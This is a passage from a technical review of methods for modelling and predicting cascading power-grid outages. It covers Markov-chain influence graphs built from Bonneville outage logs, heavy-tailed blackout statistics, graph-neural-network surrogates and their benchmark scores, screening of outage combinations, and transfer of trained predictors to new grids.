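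Very long cascades are more doubtful. Qi (2020), in *Utility Outage Data Driven Interaction Networks for Cascading Failure Analysis and Mitigation*, suspects that one with 109 generations and 143 outages may be several cascades that overlapped in time. If repeats are counted, it accounts for 108 of the log's 2,426 steps from one generation to the next.

### Outages that jump across the grid

Outages in the Northwest usually spread beyond adjacent lines. Dobson and colleagues found that the next generation of outages was on the same line in 23 per cent of cases, on a neighbouring line in 17 per cent, and further away in the other 60 per cent. Half of all steps from one generation to the next covered more than 100 miles, measured along the network, and one in eight covered more than 400.

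In *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph*, Hines, Dobson and Rezaei (2015) proposed representing cascades with a network called an influence graph. Each node is a power line, and an arrow from one line to another represents the probability that an outage of the first leads to an outage of the second in the next generation of the cascade. Failures pass between neighbours in this graph, although its connections look nothing like the physical grid.

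Hines and colleagues built their graph by simulating the removal of every possible pair of branches from a 2,896-branch model of the Polish grid. Of almost 4.2 million pairs, 3,170 caused further outages. They then doubled the flow limits of the ten lines that the graph marked as most critical to keeping a cascade going, and ran the simulations again. Cascades of 50 or more outages became 94 per cent rarer. For comparison, they upgraded ten lines chosen by a standard contingency ranking, which identifies lines that do damage if they fail first, and tested both upgrades on 614 of the worst pairs. The average load lost fell from 5,910 MW to 3,682 MW with the ranking's lines upgraded, and to 1,324 MW with the graph's.

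Researchers can also use real outage logs to find errors in a simulator. Dobson and colleagues compared the Bonneville cascades with ones that the OPA simulator produced for a model of the western North American grid. OPA reproduced the long jumps well but produced too few outages one or two buses away. The researchers suggest that it may leave out hidden faults in protection equipment and parallel lines.

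### Counting what follows what

The early influence graphs had trouble with lines that trip together. If A and B go out in the same minute and C follows, the data do not show which of them caused C's outage. Hines and colleagues attributed half of C's outage to each line. Zhou and colleagues instead treat "A and B together" as a separate state, so a cascade becomes a sequence of states ending in "no further outage". They model this sequence as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and, in their version, the number of generations so far.

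The probabilities come from counting. The following counts are invented:

| State | Times seen | Then nothing | Then B | Then C | Then B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C together | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing each count by the number of times the state occurred gives the transition probability:

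*P*[*i*, *j*] = *N*[*i*, *j*] / Σⱼ *N*[*i*, *j*]

After A, the cascade stops with probability 0.80, continues to B with probability 0.15, and continues to B and C together with probability 0.05. After B alone, it continues to C with probability 0.40.

These numbers give the distribution of cascade sizes. A cascade that starts with A has one generation with probability 0.80. It has three only if it goes from A to B to C, which has probability 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06. It has two with the remaining probability, 0.14. For a real grid, the same calculation is a series of matrix multiplications. If the row vector **π**ₖ holds the probability of each state in generation *k*, then **π**ₖ₊₁ = **π**ₖ**P**ₖ, and the "nothing" entry of each vector is the probability that the cascade has stopped by that generation.

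A planner can also use the matrix to test an upgrade. If better protection made line C 80 per cent less likely to trip after another outage, the probability of an outage spreading from B to C would fall from 0.40 to 0.08, and that of a three-generation cascade from 0.06 to 0.012. Upgrading A would make cascades start less often but would not change either probability, because no cascade in the example spreads to A.

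Guo, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis and Mitigation of Cascading Failures Using a Stochastic Interaction Graph*, also treat lines that fail together as one state. They note that a graph of single lines can link two lines even though the second never failed on its own after the first. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they discard cascades that stop after one generation, a step that would remove 87 per cent of the Bonneville cases. Their graph can therefore show how cascades continue, but not how often an ordinary outage becomes a cascade. They tested it on simulated cascades in a 140-bus model of the north-eastern grid, not on a utility's outage log.

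### Filling a matrix from sparse data

The 614 lines in the Bonneville network could in theory fail in 2⁶¹⁴ combinations. Only 1,094 of these combinations, or states, occur in the data, and half of them include several lines. A matrix with a row and a column for each state has about 1.2 million entries, but the published rates imply only about 700 observed steps from one state to another after the first step of a cascade. Most entries are therefore zero or based on a single observation.

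Zhou and colleagues deal with this in three ways. First, they pull poorly supported stopping probabilities towards the average for all states. If a state occurred *n* times and the cascade stopped there *c* times, the estimate is

(*c* + *β*₁) / (*n* + *β*₁ + *β*₂)

where the two constants come from the pooled data. For generations after the first, they are 1.10 and 0.93. A state seen once, from which the cascade went on, gets a stopping probability of 1.10 / 3.03 = 0.36 instead of zero. For a state seen 100 times with 50 stops, the estimate stays at 0.50.

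Second, they take 6 per cent of the probability of continuing and spread it evenly over all states, to allow for coincidences. Third, they account for cascades becoming harder to stop as they grow. Only 13 per cent continue past the first generation, but 31 per cent of those that reach the second continue past it, as do 73 per cent of those that reach the fifth. The data are too sparse to estimate a matrix for every generation, so they estimate one for the first step and one for all later steps. They then rescale these matrices to match the observed rate of continuation at each generation up to the ninth, and use a single pooled rate after that.

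The resulting chain gives a 96.1 per cent probability that a cascade has one or two generations, 3.7 per cent that it has three to nine, and 0.22 per cent that it has ten or more. Zhou and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by drawing 500 random samples of cascades from the log, with replacement, and rebuilding the chain each time. The estimated probability of a large cascade was accurate to within a factor of 1.44, at 95 per cent confidence.

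The chain's distribution of sizes also agrees closely with the log, but this is weak evidence for the model because the rescaling makes it agree. Zhou and colleagues used all fourteen years to build the chain. A better test would be to build it from the first ten years and predict the last four.

Qi uses the same records but estimates a separate matrix for each generation, filling its gaps from the generation before. Sami and Naeini describe a further step, in which a neural network learns to supply interactions missing from the data. These interactions may be plausible, but outage records cannot confirm a link between two lines that have never failed in succession.

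### Ten lines to reinforce

To find the lines that matter most in large cascades, Zhou and colleagues considered cascades that are still running after many generations. In the chain, the states of these cascades settle into fixed proportions that do not depend on where the cascades began. These proportions are given by the leading left eigenvector of the matrix for later steps, with the stopping state removed. A line's share is the sum of the proportions for all states that contain it, and the ten lines with the largest shares are the candidates for upgrading.

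If upgrades made these ten lines 80 per cent less likely to fail in response to other outages, the chain predicts 45 per cent fewer large cascades. For ten lines chosen at random, the average reduction is 11 per cent. The log contains about 15 large cascades over fourteen years, so a 45 per cent reduction would have meant about seven fewer.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at the ten lines that most often fail first. Cutting initial failures on those lines by 80 per cent would reduce the number of cascades of all sizes by 19 per cent, but would not change the proportion that become large. A utility that reinforced only these ten lines would miss all ten of the lines that matter most once a cascade is under way.

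The 45 per cent is less secure than the 94 per cent for Poland, even though it comes from real data. Hines and colleagues could upgrade the lines in their simulator and run the cascades again. Zhou and colleagues were working from fourteen years of real outages in the Northwest, which can't be rerun, so they changed the matrix and recalculated. They also used the same data to choose the lines and to estimate the benefit, which probably overstates it, because some lines will have ranked high by chance. The 80 per cent is an assumption, and they leave engineers to work out what upgrading each line would achieve and cost.

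### Why large cascades are rare but important

Unlike many quantities, blackout sizes have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are likely enough to affect the total noticeably. *Opportunities and challenges for probabilistic models of cascading line outages* (Dobson, 2019) plots the load lost in blackouts in western North America from 1984 to 2006. Among the larger blackouts, the probability of exceeding a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size. If one blackout in 10 exceeds 1,000 MW, about one in 100 exceeds 10,000 MW. Under an exponential distribution in which one blackout in 10 also exceeded 1,000 MW, only one in 10 billion would exceed 10,000 MW.

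The probability that a blackout exceeds size *x* is proportional to *x*⁻ᵅ, with *α* close to 1. Blackouts of 10,000 to 100,000 MW are then about a tenth as common as those of 1,000 to 10,000 MW but on average ten times as large, so the two groups account for about the same total lost load. If the cost per megawatt rises with the size of the blackout, the rarer group costs more in total, and Dobson concludes that large blackouts carry more risk than medium ones. The 2026 paper *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks* shows more generally that if cost grows as size to the power *ρ*, the exponent for cost is *α*/*ρ*, so cost has a heavier tail than size whenever *ρ* is above 1.

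*Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) finds an exponent of 0.75 for customers' costs at one American utility. When the exponent is below 1, the theoretical mean is infinite, and in practice the average never settles because a new record event eventually pushes it up again. The paper proposes averaging the logarithm of the cost instead, which does settle. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) applies the same idea to the number of outages in an event, and extends the fitted trend to events larger than any yet observed. This extension works only if the trend continues beyond the data, and the trend must end at some point because the grid is finite.

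The length of cascades in the Bonneville log is heavy-tailed as well. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) reports that the probability of a cascade having exactly *k* generations is proportional to *k*⁻³. With this formula, about 1,000 cascades are enough to estimate the probability of a large one to within a factor of 1.5, which is about two years of data at the log's average of 478 cascades a year. But the formula has only one number to estimate, whereas finding out which lines carry large cascades requires estimating a whole matrix, and fourteen years of data are barely enough for that.

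### A past grid and an average hour

The grid has changed since the outage log was recorded, so a model learned from it may be out of date. Zhou and colleagues treat the grid as constant over the log's fourteen years, although Dobson and colleagues show that new lines kept appearing in the later data. Zhou and colleagues reply that a utility has records of such changes and could partly correct for them. That is reasonable for retired lines, but new lines are harder to correct for because they have no outage history and change the flows on older lines. The log also covers only lines, so a cascade of solar plants tripping on high voltage, as in Spain, would hardly show up in it.

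The model also gives the same probabilities on a calm night as on a stormy afternoon. Dobson's 2018 analysis indicates how much this matters:

| Condition | Cascades reaching ten generations | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Storm in the area | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Peak hours (3 to 8 pm) | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| June to September | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Zhou and colleagues suggest dividing the log by weather or loading and building a graph for each part. This would help, but it would also worsen the shortage of data. Judging by the published probabilities, only about one cascade in twenty happened during a storm, so the storm matrix would have to be estimated from a few hundred cascades.

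Storms also make the list of lines to upgrade harder to interpret. Two lines may fail in succession only because the same storms hit both, and a better relay on the second would not prevent that. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their chain does not distinguish between causes of failure. They recommend checking the utility's event logs and cause codes for each critical line, which is practical for a list of ten.

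*Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) adds the operating state to the model, including every earlier outage and the present loading of each line. A program learns by trial and error whether to disconnect one more line after each generation to block the cascade's path or do nothing. Historical generations typically come 10 to 20 minutes apart, which leaves time for this decision. In 1,000 simulated cascades on the IEEE 118-bus system, the program clearly reduced the number of generations and line outages, but reduced the load lost only slightly.

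The Bonneville log does not record line loadings, so the program had to learn from a simulator in which lines trip only when overloaded. It accounts for the grid's operating state but loses the main advantage of a log, which is that the outages are real. The program's designers propose calibrating the simulator against historical outages.

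## Graph neural networks trained on simulated cascades

The Bonneville outage log contains few large cascades and does not record how much power each line was carrying. A simulator can produce thousands of cascades in a few hours and record every flow and voltage. Most learned predictors therefore train on simulated cascades. Many are graph neural networks that serve as surrogates for the simulator.

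Chadaga, Wu and Modiano (2024), in *Power Failure Cascade Prediction using Graph Neural Networks*, built a fairly simple graph neural network. It takes the layout of the grid, the power entering or leaving at each bus, and the two branches that fail first. In a single pass, it predicts whether each other branch will fail and, if so, in which round. It ran almost a hundred times faster than the simulator. It also made about half as many errors as influence models in predicting which branches would end up out of service. Influence models are related to the influence graph and need separate training for each level of demand.

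In *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs for Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Grids*, Sevak, Jadhav and Bui describe PI-GN-JODE, which adds three components meant to imitate the physics of a cascade. Its scores on the IEEE 118-bus system are almost perfect, but they depend a good deal on how its designers generated the training cascades and on what information was directly available in the model's input.

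### Making the cascades

Sevak and colleagues simulated 20,000 cases for each of two test grids, one with 24 buses and one with 118. For each 118-bus case, they multiplied normal demand by a random factor between 1.0 and 1.6 and removed one to four branches, usually two or three. They favoured heavily loaded branches and lines near the edge of the grid, where an outage can leave customers without power. A branch carrying more than 120 per cent of its rating trips immediately, while one carrying between 95 and 120 per cent trips only if the overload lasts two or three rounds. The simulation stops when nothing more trips or when the program can no longer solve the flow equations.

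On the 24-bus grid, demand varied from 0.6 to 1.4 times normal, and 70 per cent of cases started with a single outage. For both grids, all cases with the same demand pattern went into the same set, either training or test, so the model could not benefit from having trained on a test pattern.

*PowerGraph* (Varbella, Amara and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark dataset for comparing models, with 21,500 to 122,500 cases for each of four grids. Its simulator also models automatic load shedding when frequency or voltage drops. An earlier study found that the simulator's blackout sizes for western North America are consistent with the historical record. The table compares three sets of simulated cascades on the 118-bus grid.

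| | Sevak and colleagues | Chadaga and colleagues | Varbella and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow calculation | Alternating current | DC approximation | Alternating current |
| Demand | 1.0 to 1.6 times normal | 1 to 2 times normal | Sampled from a year of demand |
| First outages | One to four branches, favouring heavily loaded ones | Two branches at random | One or more branches at random |
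| Further trips | At once above 120% of rating, later above 95% | At once above 100% | When overloaded |

These choices largely determine how often cascades occur in a dataset. On the same 118-bus grid, cascades occur in 16 per cent of Sevak and colleagues' simulated cases but only about 1 per cent of PowerGraph's. Neither figure estimates the risk on a real grid, and a model's false-alarm rate on one dataset may not hold on the other.

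The simulator behind PI-GN-JODE also leaves out much of what spreads real cascades. Sevak and colleagues acknowledge that it does not model hidden relay faults, which show up only when a disturbance requires the faulty relay to act. It does not model operators or automatic schemes for stopping a cascade. The first Ohio lines to trip in 2003 touched trees while loaded well within their ratings, so this simulator would have kept them in service. Its only voltage rule is for low voltage, so it could not reproduce the Iberian cascade either.

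### From message passing to a prediction

The model takes as input 11 numbers for each bus, including its voltage, demand and generation, and 12 for each branch, including its loading, impedance and rating. Both sets include a flag for whether the component is part of the initial outage. The model then runs four rounds of message passing on the 118-bus grid, or three on the 24-bus grid. In each round, every bus updates its state using the states of its neighbours. The model weights each neighbour according to the states of the two buses and the properties of the branch between them, so a heavily loaded line can count for more than a lightly loaded one.

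Next comes the continuous step, which is meant to represent power redistributing itself between trips. It uses an ordinary differential equation (the "ODE" in the model's name), in which a learned function *f* gives the rate at which the states of all the buses, *H*, change:

d*H*/d*t* = *f*(*H*)

A solver would normally follow such an equation through many small steps. To save memory, Sevak and colleagues take a single step of length 1:

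*H*₁ = *H*₀ + *f*(*H*₀)

This step amounts to one more round of message passing, with the result added to the old state. It does not correspond to any number of seconds, so an operator cannot use it to estimate how much time is left. Lines on a real grid take minutes to heat up, but the simulator represents this heating only by counting rounds.

The trip step, or "jump", deals with sudden changes. For each branch, a small network estimates the probability of a trip from the branch's properties and the states of the buses at its two ends. If the probability is above 0.5, another small network changes the states of those buses. The model then makes four predictions from the final states: which branches fail, which buses fail, whether the cascade cuts off at least 5 per cent of demand, and how much demand it cuts off.

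During training, the model also pays a penalty for violating power balance. At every bus, the power that arrives must equal the power that leaves, once local generation and demand are counted. Two further small networks estimate the net power *p̂*ᵢ that generators and customers inject at bus *i*, and the flow *f̂*ᵢⱼ from bus *i* to bus *j*. For a grid of *n* buses, the penalty is

*L* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ‖ *p̂*ᵢ + Σⱼ *f̂*ⱼᵢ − Σⱼ *f̂*ᵢⱼ ‖²

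Suppose the model estimates that 20 MW enters the grid at a bus, 50 MW arrives from neighbouring buses and 70 MW leaves. Inflow equals outflow, so the bus adds nothing to the penalty. If only 60 MW left, the imbalance would be 10 MW and the bus would add its square, 100, to the sum. The actual formula does the same for reactive power.

However, the model produces every quantity in this formula itself. The formula doesn't compare the estimated flows with the simulator's flows, so a model that estimated zero for every quantity would incur no penalty. The term may still help the model learn useful internal states, but it doesn't guarantee that a predicted cascade obeys the laws of physics.

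### What the 118-bus scores measure

Sevak and colleagues compared the full model with versions that lack one or more components and with simpler neural networks. They scored predictions of demand not served using R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average. A perfect model scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

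| Model | PR-AUC for branch failures | R² for demand not served |
|---|---|---|
| Full PI-GN-JODE | 0.991 | 0.951 |
| Without the power-balance penalty | 0.960 | 0.858 |
| Without the trip step | 0.945 | 0.844 |
| Without the continuous step | 0.929 | 0.848 |
| Without all three | 0.949 | 0.855 |
| Standard graph convolutional network | 0.948 | 0.912 |
| Simple network without message passing | 0.946 | 0.855 |

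The simple network in the last row scores 0.946, which is surprising because it processes each bus and branch separately and so should have no information about power arriving from elsewhere. Its input may partly explain the score. Sevak and colleagues describe the input in one place as the state of the grid before the initial outage, and in another as the state after it. If it is the state after the outage, each branch's loading already shows whether it is above 120 per cent and about to trip, so a single threshold would find the first round of failures. No 118-bus cascade in the data lasts more than two rounds, so the first round is a large part of what the network has to predict.

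The paper also gives two rates of branch failure for this grid, 0.08 per cent in the description of the data and 1.4 per cent in the discussion of the scores. If failures occur only in the 16 per cent of cases with a cascade, the lower rate means about one further failure per cascade and the higher rate about 16.

The initial outages could explain the gap. They remove an average of 2.45 of the grid's 186 branches, or 1.32 per cent, and adding 0.08 per cent gives 1.40 per cent. If both the higher rate and the scores include these outages, about 94 per cent of the "failures" were already marked in the input. A network could then score about 0.94 just by copying the marks, which is close to what most of the weaker models scored.

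This is an inference from the arithmetic, and some evidence is against it. A model that only copied the marks would get an F1 of about 0.97, but the simpler networks reached only 0.91. On the 24-bus grid, the 2.5 per cent failure rate is too low to include the initial outages, which alone would make up 3.6 per cent. But until it is clear which failures the 118-bus score counts, 0.991 is weak evidence that the model can follow a cascade.

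The table is also poor evidence for the value of the physics. Sevak and colleagues credit the power-balance penalty with the largest gain in predicting demand not served, because R² rises from 0.858 to 0.951 when they add it last. But removing either of the other two components lowers R² slightly more, and removing all three lowers it about as much as removing one. The standard graph network, which has none of the three, reaches 0.912. They conclude that the components work only in combination. Chance variation between training runs may also have played a part. They report that variation for the 24-bus grid but not for this one.

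The 24-bus results are stronger evidence for message passing. PI-GN-JODE scores 0.868 for branch failures and the simple network 0.494, with R² values of 0.708 and 0.412 respectively. The branch scores varied by only about 0.01 over three training runs, so chance does not explain the gap. Cascades on this grid last up to five rounds, so predicting them takes more than listing the overloaded branches. Sevak and colleagues attribute the wider gap to a lower rate of branch failures, but the 24-bus rate of 2.5 per cent is higher than either rate for the 118-bus grid. They also report no scores for the standard graph network on the 24-bus grid, so the results are better evidence for message passing in general than for their three additions.

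### One round at a time

PI-GN-JODE can also predict a cascade round by round. It predicts the next failures, marks those components as failed, and uses the result as its input for the following round. An operator would learn the order of failures as well as the final outcome. But a mistake in an early round can make later predictions wrong too. A model with a 95 per cent chance of getting each round right would get two rounds in a row right 90 per cent of the time, and five in a row 77 per cent of the time.

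To prepare the model for its own mistakes, Sevak and colleagues began training by giving it the true failures after each round, then gradually replaced them with its predictions. The model did best while about 30 per cent of the updates still used the true failures and got worse when the share fell below 20 per cent, but a forecast made in advance must rely entirely on predictions.

| Grid | Score | All at once | Round by round |
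|---|---|---|---|
| 24-bus | PR-AUC for branches | 0.868 | 0.842 |
| 24-bus | R² for demand not served | 0.708 | 0.648 |
| 118-bus | PR-AUC for branches | 0.991 | 0.887 |
| 118-bus | R² for demand not served | 0.951 | 0.728 |

Accuracy falls much further on the 118-bus grid, where cascades last at most two rounds, than on the 24-bus grid, where they can last five. If the drop came only from errors building up over time, the reverse would be more likely, because a two-round cascade passes predictions forward only once. Sevak and colleagues cite the larger number of branches, the short cascades and the very high starting score as reasons. The round-by-round model does worse on the 118-bus grid than the simple network does in a single pass.

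In *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, Liu and Tian (2026) found much slower growth in error. Their model predicts each line's loading as a fraction of its limit on a grid with 14 substations, with an average error of 0.030 after one step and 0.037 after five. This error measures something different from the PR-AUC because it is averaged over every line, including those that stay in service. Simulations that collapse also have no valid data for the remaining steps, so the five-step figure probably leaves out some of the worst cascades. When Liu and Tian use the model to control the grid, they avoid most of this growth in error by carrying out only the first action and then predicting again from the observed state.

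Some researchers now model cascades with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, by treating each cascade as a sentence and each failed line as a word. The transformer first learns the layout of the grid from random walks along its lines, then trains on sequences of failures. Given an initial failure, it predicts the rest of the sequence. Unlike the Markov chain built from the Bonneville log, it can use all the earlier failures, so it can learn that line C fails only after lines A and B have both failed, even if they failed in different rounds. But each prediction still depends on the model's earlier predictions, so errors can accumulate.

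### A benchmark with few cascades

PowerGraph sorts its cases into four classes, according to whether any further branch trips and whether customers lose power. The main test is to distinguish cases with lost load from cases without it. Varbella and colleagues score this by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of cases without lost load that the model classifies correctly. Their best models score between 0.983 and 0.998, with the highest score on the 118-bus grid.

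That score depends very little on how well the model recognises cascades. Only 11 of the 122,500 cases on the 118-bus grid combine a cascade with lost load. In about 6,000 others (5 per cent), customers lose power without any further branch tripping. A model that recognised all 6,000 but missed all 11 cascades would lose only about 0.001 of its score. The test set is a tenth of the data, so it probably contains just one or two of the 11.

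The 24-bus part of the benchmark is more useful because 16 per cent of its cases are cascades with lost load. Sevak and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 0.996 on this part. They retrained PI-GN-JODE on PowerGraph's own cases before testing it, so the result shows that the same design can learn from a second simulator, but not that a model trained on one simulator can predict the other's cascades, let alone those of a grid it has never seen. The version without the three physical components scored 0.995, a difference well within the variation between runs.

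A model with a balanced accuracy of 0.996 could still produce mostly false alarms in a control room. If it correctly classified 99.6 per cent of both dangerous and harmless situations, and one situation in 1,000 was dangerous, only about a fifth of its alarms would be correct.

The models in PowerGraph are much worse at predicting how much load a cascade cuts off. R² is 0.43 at best, on the 24-bus grid, and below 0.26 on the other three. The mean squared error on the 118-bus grid is only 0.000003, but when hardly any case loses much load, a model that always predicts almost no loss also has a tiny error. Sevak and colleagues report only the squared error for this benchmark, 0.0003 against 0.0027 for the best earlier model they list. However, Varbella and colleagues report 0.0008 for their own best model on the same grid, which would make the improvement about threefold instead of ninefold.

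For each cascade with lost load, Varbella and colleagues also used several methods to find the branches their models relied on, meaning those whose removal from the input most changed the model's answer. They compared these with the branches that had tripped in the simulation. The methods that best identified what the model relied on selected none of the tripped branches. A model can evidently recognise a dangerous situation without tracing the cascade. That may be enough for an alarm, but someone choosing which line to relieve needs to know the cascade's path.

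### When simpler models do as well

*Artificial intelligence-driven framework for predicting cascading failure paths in power grids* (Guo and Xing, 2026) compares six standard methods with an influence model and graph neural networks on grids of 39 to 300 buses. Three of the standard methods performed consistently well: logistic regression (which combines the inputs in one weighted formula), support vector machines (which draw a boundary between classes), and ordinary neural networks without message passing. The other methods had weaknesses when demand rose moderately.

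*Artificial Intelligence-Based Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Systems* (Guo and Xing, 2026), an earlier conference paper, found that the best method depends on the grid. On the 39-bus grid, a method that looks up the most similar training cases was the most accurate but also the slowest. On the 118-bus grid, support vector machines and logistic regression were highly accurate.

If the training and test cases come from the same grid, a simple model can learn a separate formula for every line, so a graph neural network gains no advantage from its shared functions.

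Graph neural networks can also predict rare outcomes poorly. In *Prediction of Cascading Failure Size Using a Graph Neural Network*, Chen, Guo and colleagues used 7,500 simulated scenarios on a 140-bus model of the north-eastern grid. Their models predicted whether demand at each bus would change by less than 5 MW, by 5 to 40 MW, or by more than 40 MW in the next stage of the cascade. Changes of less than 5 MW made up 78 per cent of the data, and changes of more than 40 MW made up 3 per cent. They scored each model by adding up its accuracy on the three classes, so a perfect model would score 3.

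A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, scored 1.72. Two standard graph neural networks scored 1.00, the score a model would get by always predicting the smallest change. Chen and colleagues' network scored 2.13. It gives extra weight to rare classes during training, which may have helped as much as the network's structure.

*Predicting Cascading Failures in Power Systems using Machine Learning* (Pani, Bera and Samal, 2024) found that a random forest (90.1 per cent accuracy) and an ordinary neural network (90.0 per cent) performed almost equally well on another task, predicting how soon a cascade will speed up. A new graph neural network should therefore beat a well-tuned simple model, as well as other graph networks, before anyone credits its score to the way it represents the grid.

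### Surrogates as fast filters

PI-GN-JODE needs about 5 milliseconds per prediction on a graphics processor. Sevak and colleagues report that this is 100 to 400 times faster than their simulator, so the simulator would take between half a second and two seconds per case. At 5 milliseconds each, the 1,055,240 triple outages of the 118-bus grid would take about an hour and a half, compared with twelve days for a simulator that takes one second per case. The grid's 48 million quadruple outages would take almost three days. An engineer could therefore check combinations with roughly one more simultaneous outage in the same amount of time.

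The speed is most useful when the surrogate is used only to choose which cases to simulate in full. If it passed the 1 per cent of the triple outages it ranked most dangerous to a simulator that takes one second per case, the simulator would need about three hours. False alarms would use some computing time but would never reach an operator.

*Anticipating contingengies in power grids using fast neural net screening* (2018) proposed using a neural network to rank outages by danger. The simulator at RTE, the French transmission operator, took about 300 milliseconds per flow calculation, while the network could do 5,900 a second. Whole cascades still required too much computation, even for a small test grid. In *A Machine-Learning Surrogate for Component Criticality Ranking in Interdependent Power-Communication Networks*, Roy and Hylviu (2026) built a surrogate that screens outages about 158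 times faster than their simulator. Like the 2018 paper, they recommend screening with the learned model and checking selected cases with the simulator.

A model used as a filter needs to rank cases correctly, but its predicted values can be wrong. In one example from Liu and Tian, a line was carrying 180 per cent of its limit and the model compared eight possible actions. It ranked reconnecting a certain line first, predicting that this would leave the worst loading at 173 per cent. In the simulator, that action brought the loading down to 87 per cent, while the other seven all led to a cascade. Over the whole test set, the model's first choice was the best action 68 per cent of the time, and the best action was among its top three 88 per cent of the time. Simulating the top three would therefore find the best action in many of the cases where the first choice is wrong.

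Missed cases are harder to deal with, because nobody simulates the outages that the filter rejects. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, proposes running a full flow calculation on a random sample of the single outages that a fast surrogate suggests skipping. The results set a limit on the share of skipped outages that would overload a line. If all 300 outages in a random sample were safe, for example, the operator could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the skipped outages were unsafe. This holds however bad the surrogate is, because a bad surrogate fails the check and the operator has to simulate more cases.

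In tests on three grids of up to 1,354 buses, Manoharan reduced the number of full calculations by 29 to 75 per cent. Even a 75 per cent reduction makes the work only about four times faster, far short of the hundredfold gains that surrogates achieve without a guarantee. The limit also applies only to the share of unsafe cases, not their severity. That is reasonable for overloads after a single outage but less reassuring for cascades, where a few missed cases could account for most of the risk.

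Ranking every combination also becomes impractical as the number of simultaneous outages grows, even with a surrogate. *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026) therefore trains a model to directly propose severe combinations of up to 15 branch outages on the 118-bus grid, then checks them with full flow calculations. Its comparison of screening methods includes only cases where the program can solve the flow equations. This may exclude some of the worst outages, since such programs often fail to find a solution when the grid is close to collapse.

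Because the filter leaves only a short list, engineers could use a more realistic simulator for the second stage, with relays, generator dynamics and voltage control. This would correct some of the surrogate's false alarms, including those caused by training on a simplified simulator. It would help less with cascades that the simplified simulator cannot produce. The surrogate's training data contains no examples of these, so most would rank too low to reach the second stage.

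## Applying a trained predictor to a different grid

Researchers usually test a cascade predictor on the same grid it was trained on, but real grid layouts change often. Operators take lines out for maintenance, faults remove others, and utilities build new ones. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) describes the rapid layout changes forced by public safety power shutoffs, in which utilities switch off lines, usually to avoid starting wildfires.

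Transfer means using a model trained on one grid to make predictions about another. It is difficult because a new layout changes the flows the model receives as input and may change the number of inputs. Wu, Scaglione and colleagues (2025) note in *Universal Graph Learning for Power System Reconfigurations* that most learned models for power systems remain specific to one system.

### Adding or removing a line

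Even a small change in a grid's layout can cause large errors. In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested three foundation models, which are trained on many grids and are meant to work on new ones. These models predict flows or generator settings, not cascades, but a cascade simulator also has to recalculate flows after every trip.

One of the models, GENCO, had received extra training on solved cases of the 118-bus grid. Its error rose by a factor of up to 5.5 near missing lines and up to 20 near a single added line, but was still lower than that of the DC approximation. Adding training cases reduced the error on the modified grids only up to 10,000 cases.

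Additions are harder because the training data contained only the intact grid and grids with a line missing. The DC approximation describes a grid by a matrix **B**, to which each line contributes a term *b***aa**ᵀ. Here *b* is a positive number and the vector **a** marks the two ends of the line. Removing a line subtracts its term, and adding a line adds one:

**B**₋ = **B**₀ − *b***aa**ᵀ and **B**₊ = **B**₀ + *b***aa**ᵀ

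Such a term is never negative, in the sense that **x**ᵀ**aa**ᵀ**x** ≥ 0 for every vector **x**. A grid with missing lines, or any average of such grids, therefore lies "below" the original, while a grid with an extra line lies "above" it. The model has no examples of grids with an extra line, so it has to extrapolate to them. Cascades only remove lines, so this weakness matters most when the utility builds a line or operators switch an extra one into service, as they did in Spain and France before the Iberian blackout.

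The errors can be much larger on an entirely new grid. Another of the models, LUMINA, was five times more accurate than the DC approximation on a grid from its training set. But on a new grid that resembled its training grids in size and four other properties, its error was 17 times that of the DC approximation. None of the three models indicates when its answer may be wrong.

### Estimating the final size from four steps

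In *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction*, Biswas and Naeini (2026) trained models on the 118-bus grid, which has 186 lines, to use a cascade's first four steps to predict how large it will become. They then applied the models to the IEEE 300-bus system, which has 411 lines.

Biswas and Naeini simulated 30,000 cascades on each grid, using the DC approximation. Each cascade starts with the loss of two lines, and overloaded lines then trip one at a time until no overloads remain. They sorted the cascades by the share of lines lost, which can differ from the share of customers who lose power.

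| Class | Lines lost | Cascades on 118 buses | Cascades on 300 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 to 10% | 3,466 | 2,964 |
| Medium | 10 to 30% | 13,303 | 12,443 |
| Large | 30 to 60% | 10,108 | 13,206 |
| Very large | Over 60% | 3,123 | 1,387 |

In the worked example, five lines are out by the fourth step. A very large cascade on the 300-bus grid takes out at least 247 lines, so the model has to predict from about five failures whether more than 240 others will follow.

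Two models process each cascade. One is a graph neural network in which each node is a line and the input is the line's flow after each of the four steps. The other is Llama 3, an open 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta, which Biswas and Naeini fine-tuned (trained further) on their own examples.

The language model receives the cascade as text that lists four flows for every line, with zeros for failed lines, and then gives summary figures such as the overall level of flow, the average distance between the failed lines and how central the first two were in the network. One version also lists which lines are adjacent. The text ends with a request for a class number from 0 to 3.

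One of the summary figures measures how uneven the flows are. It compares the flow *p*ᵢ on each line with the average flow on the neighbouring lines and adds up the differences:

*S* = Σᵢ | *p*ᵢ − average of *p* over the neighbours of *i* |

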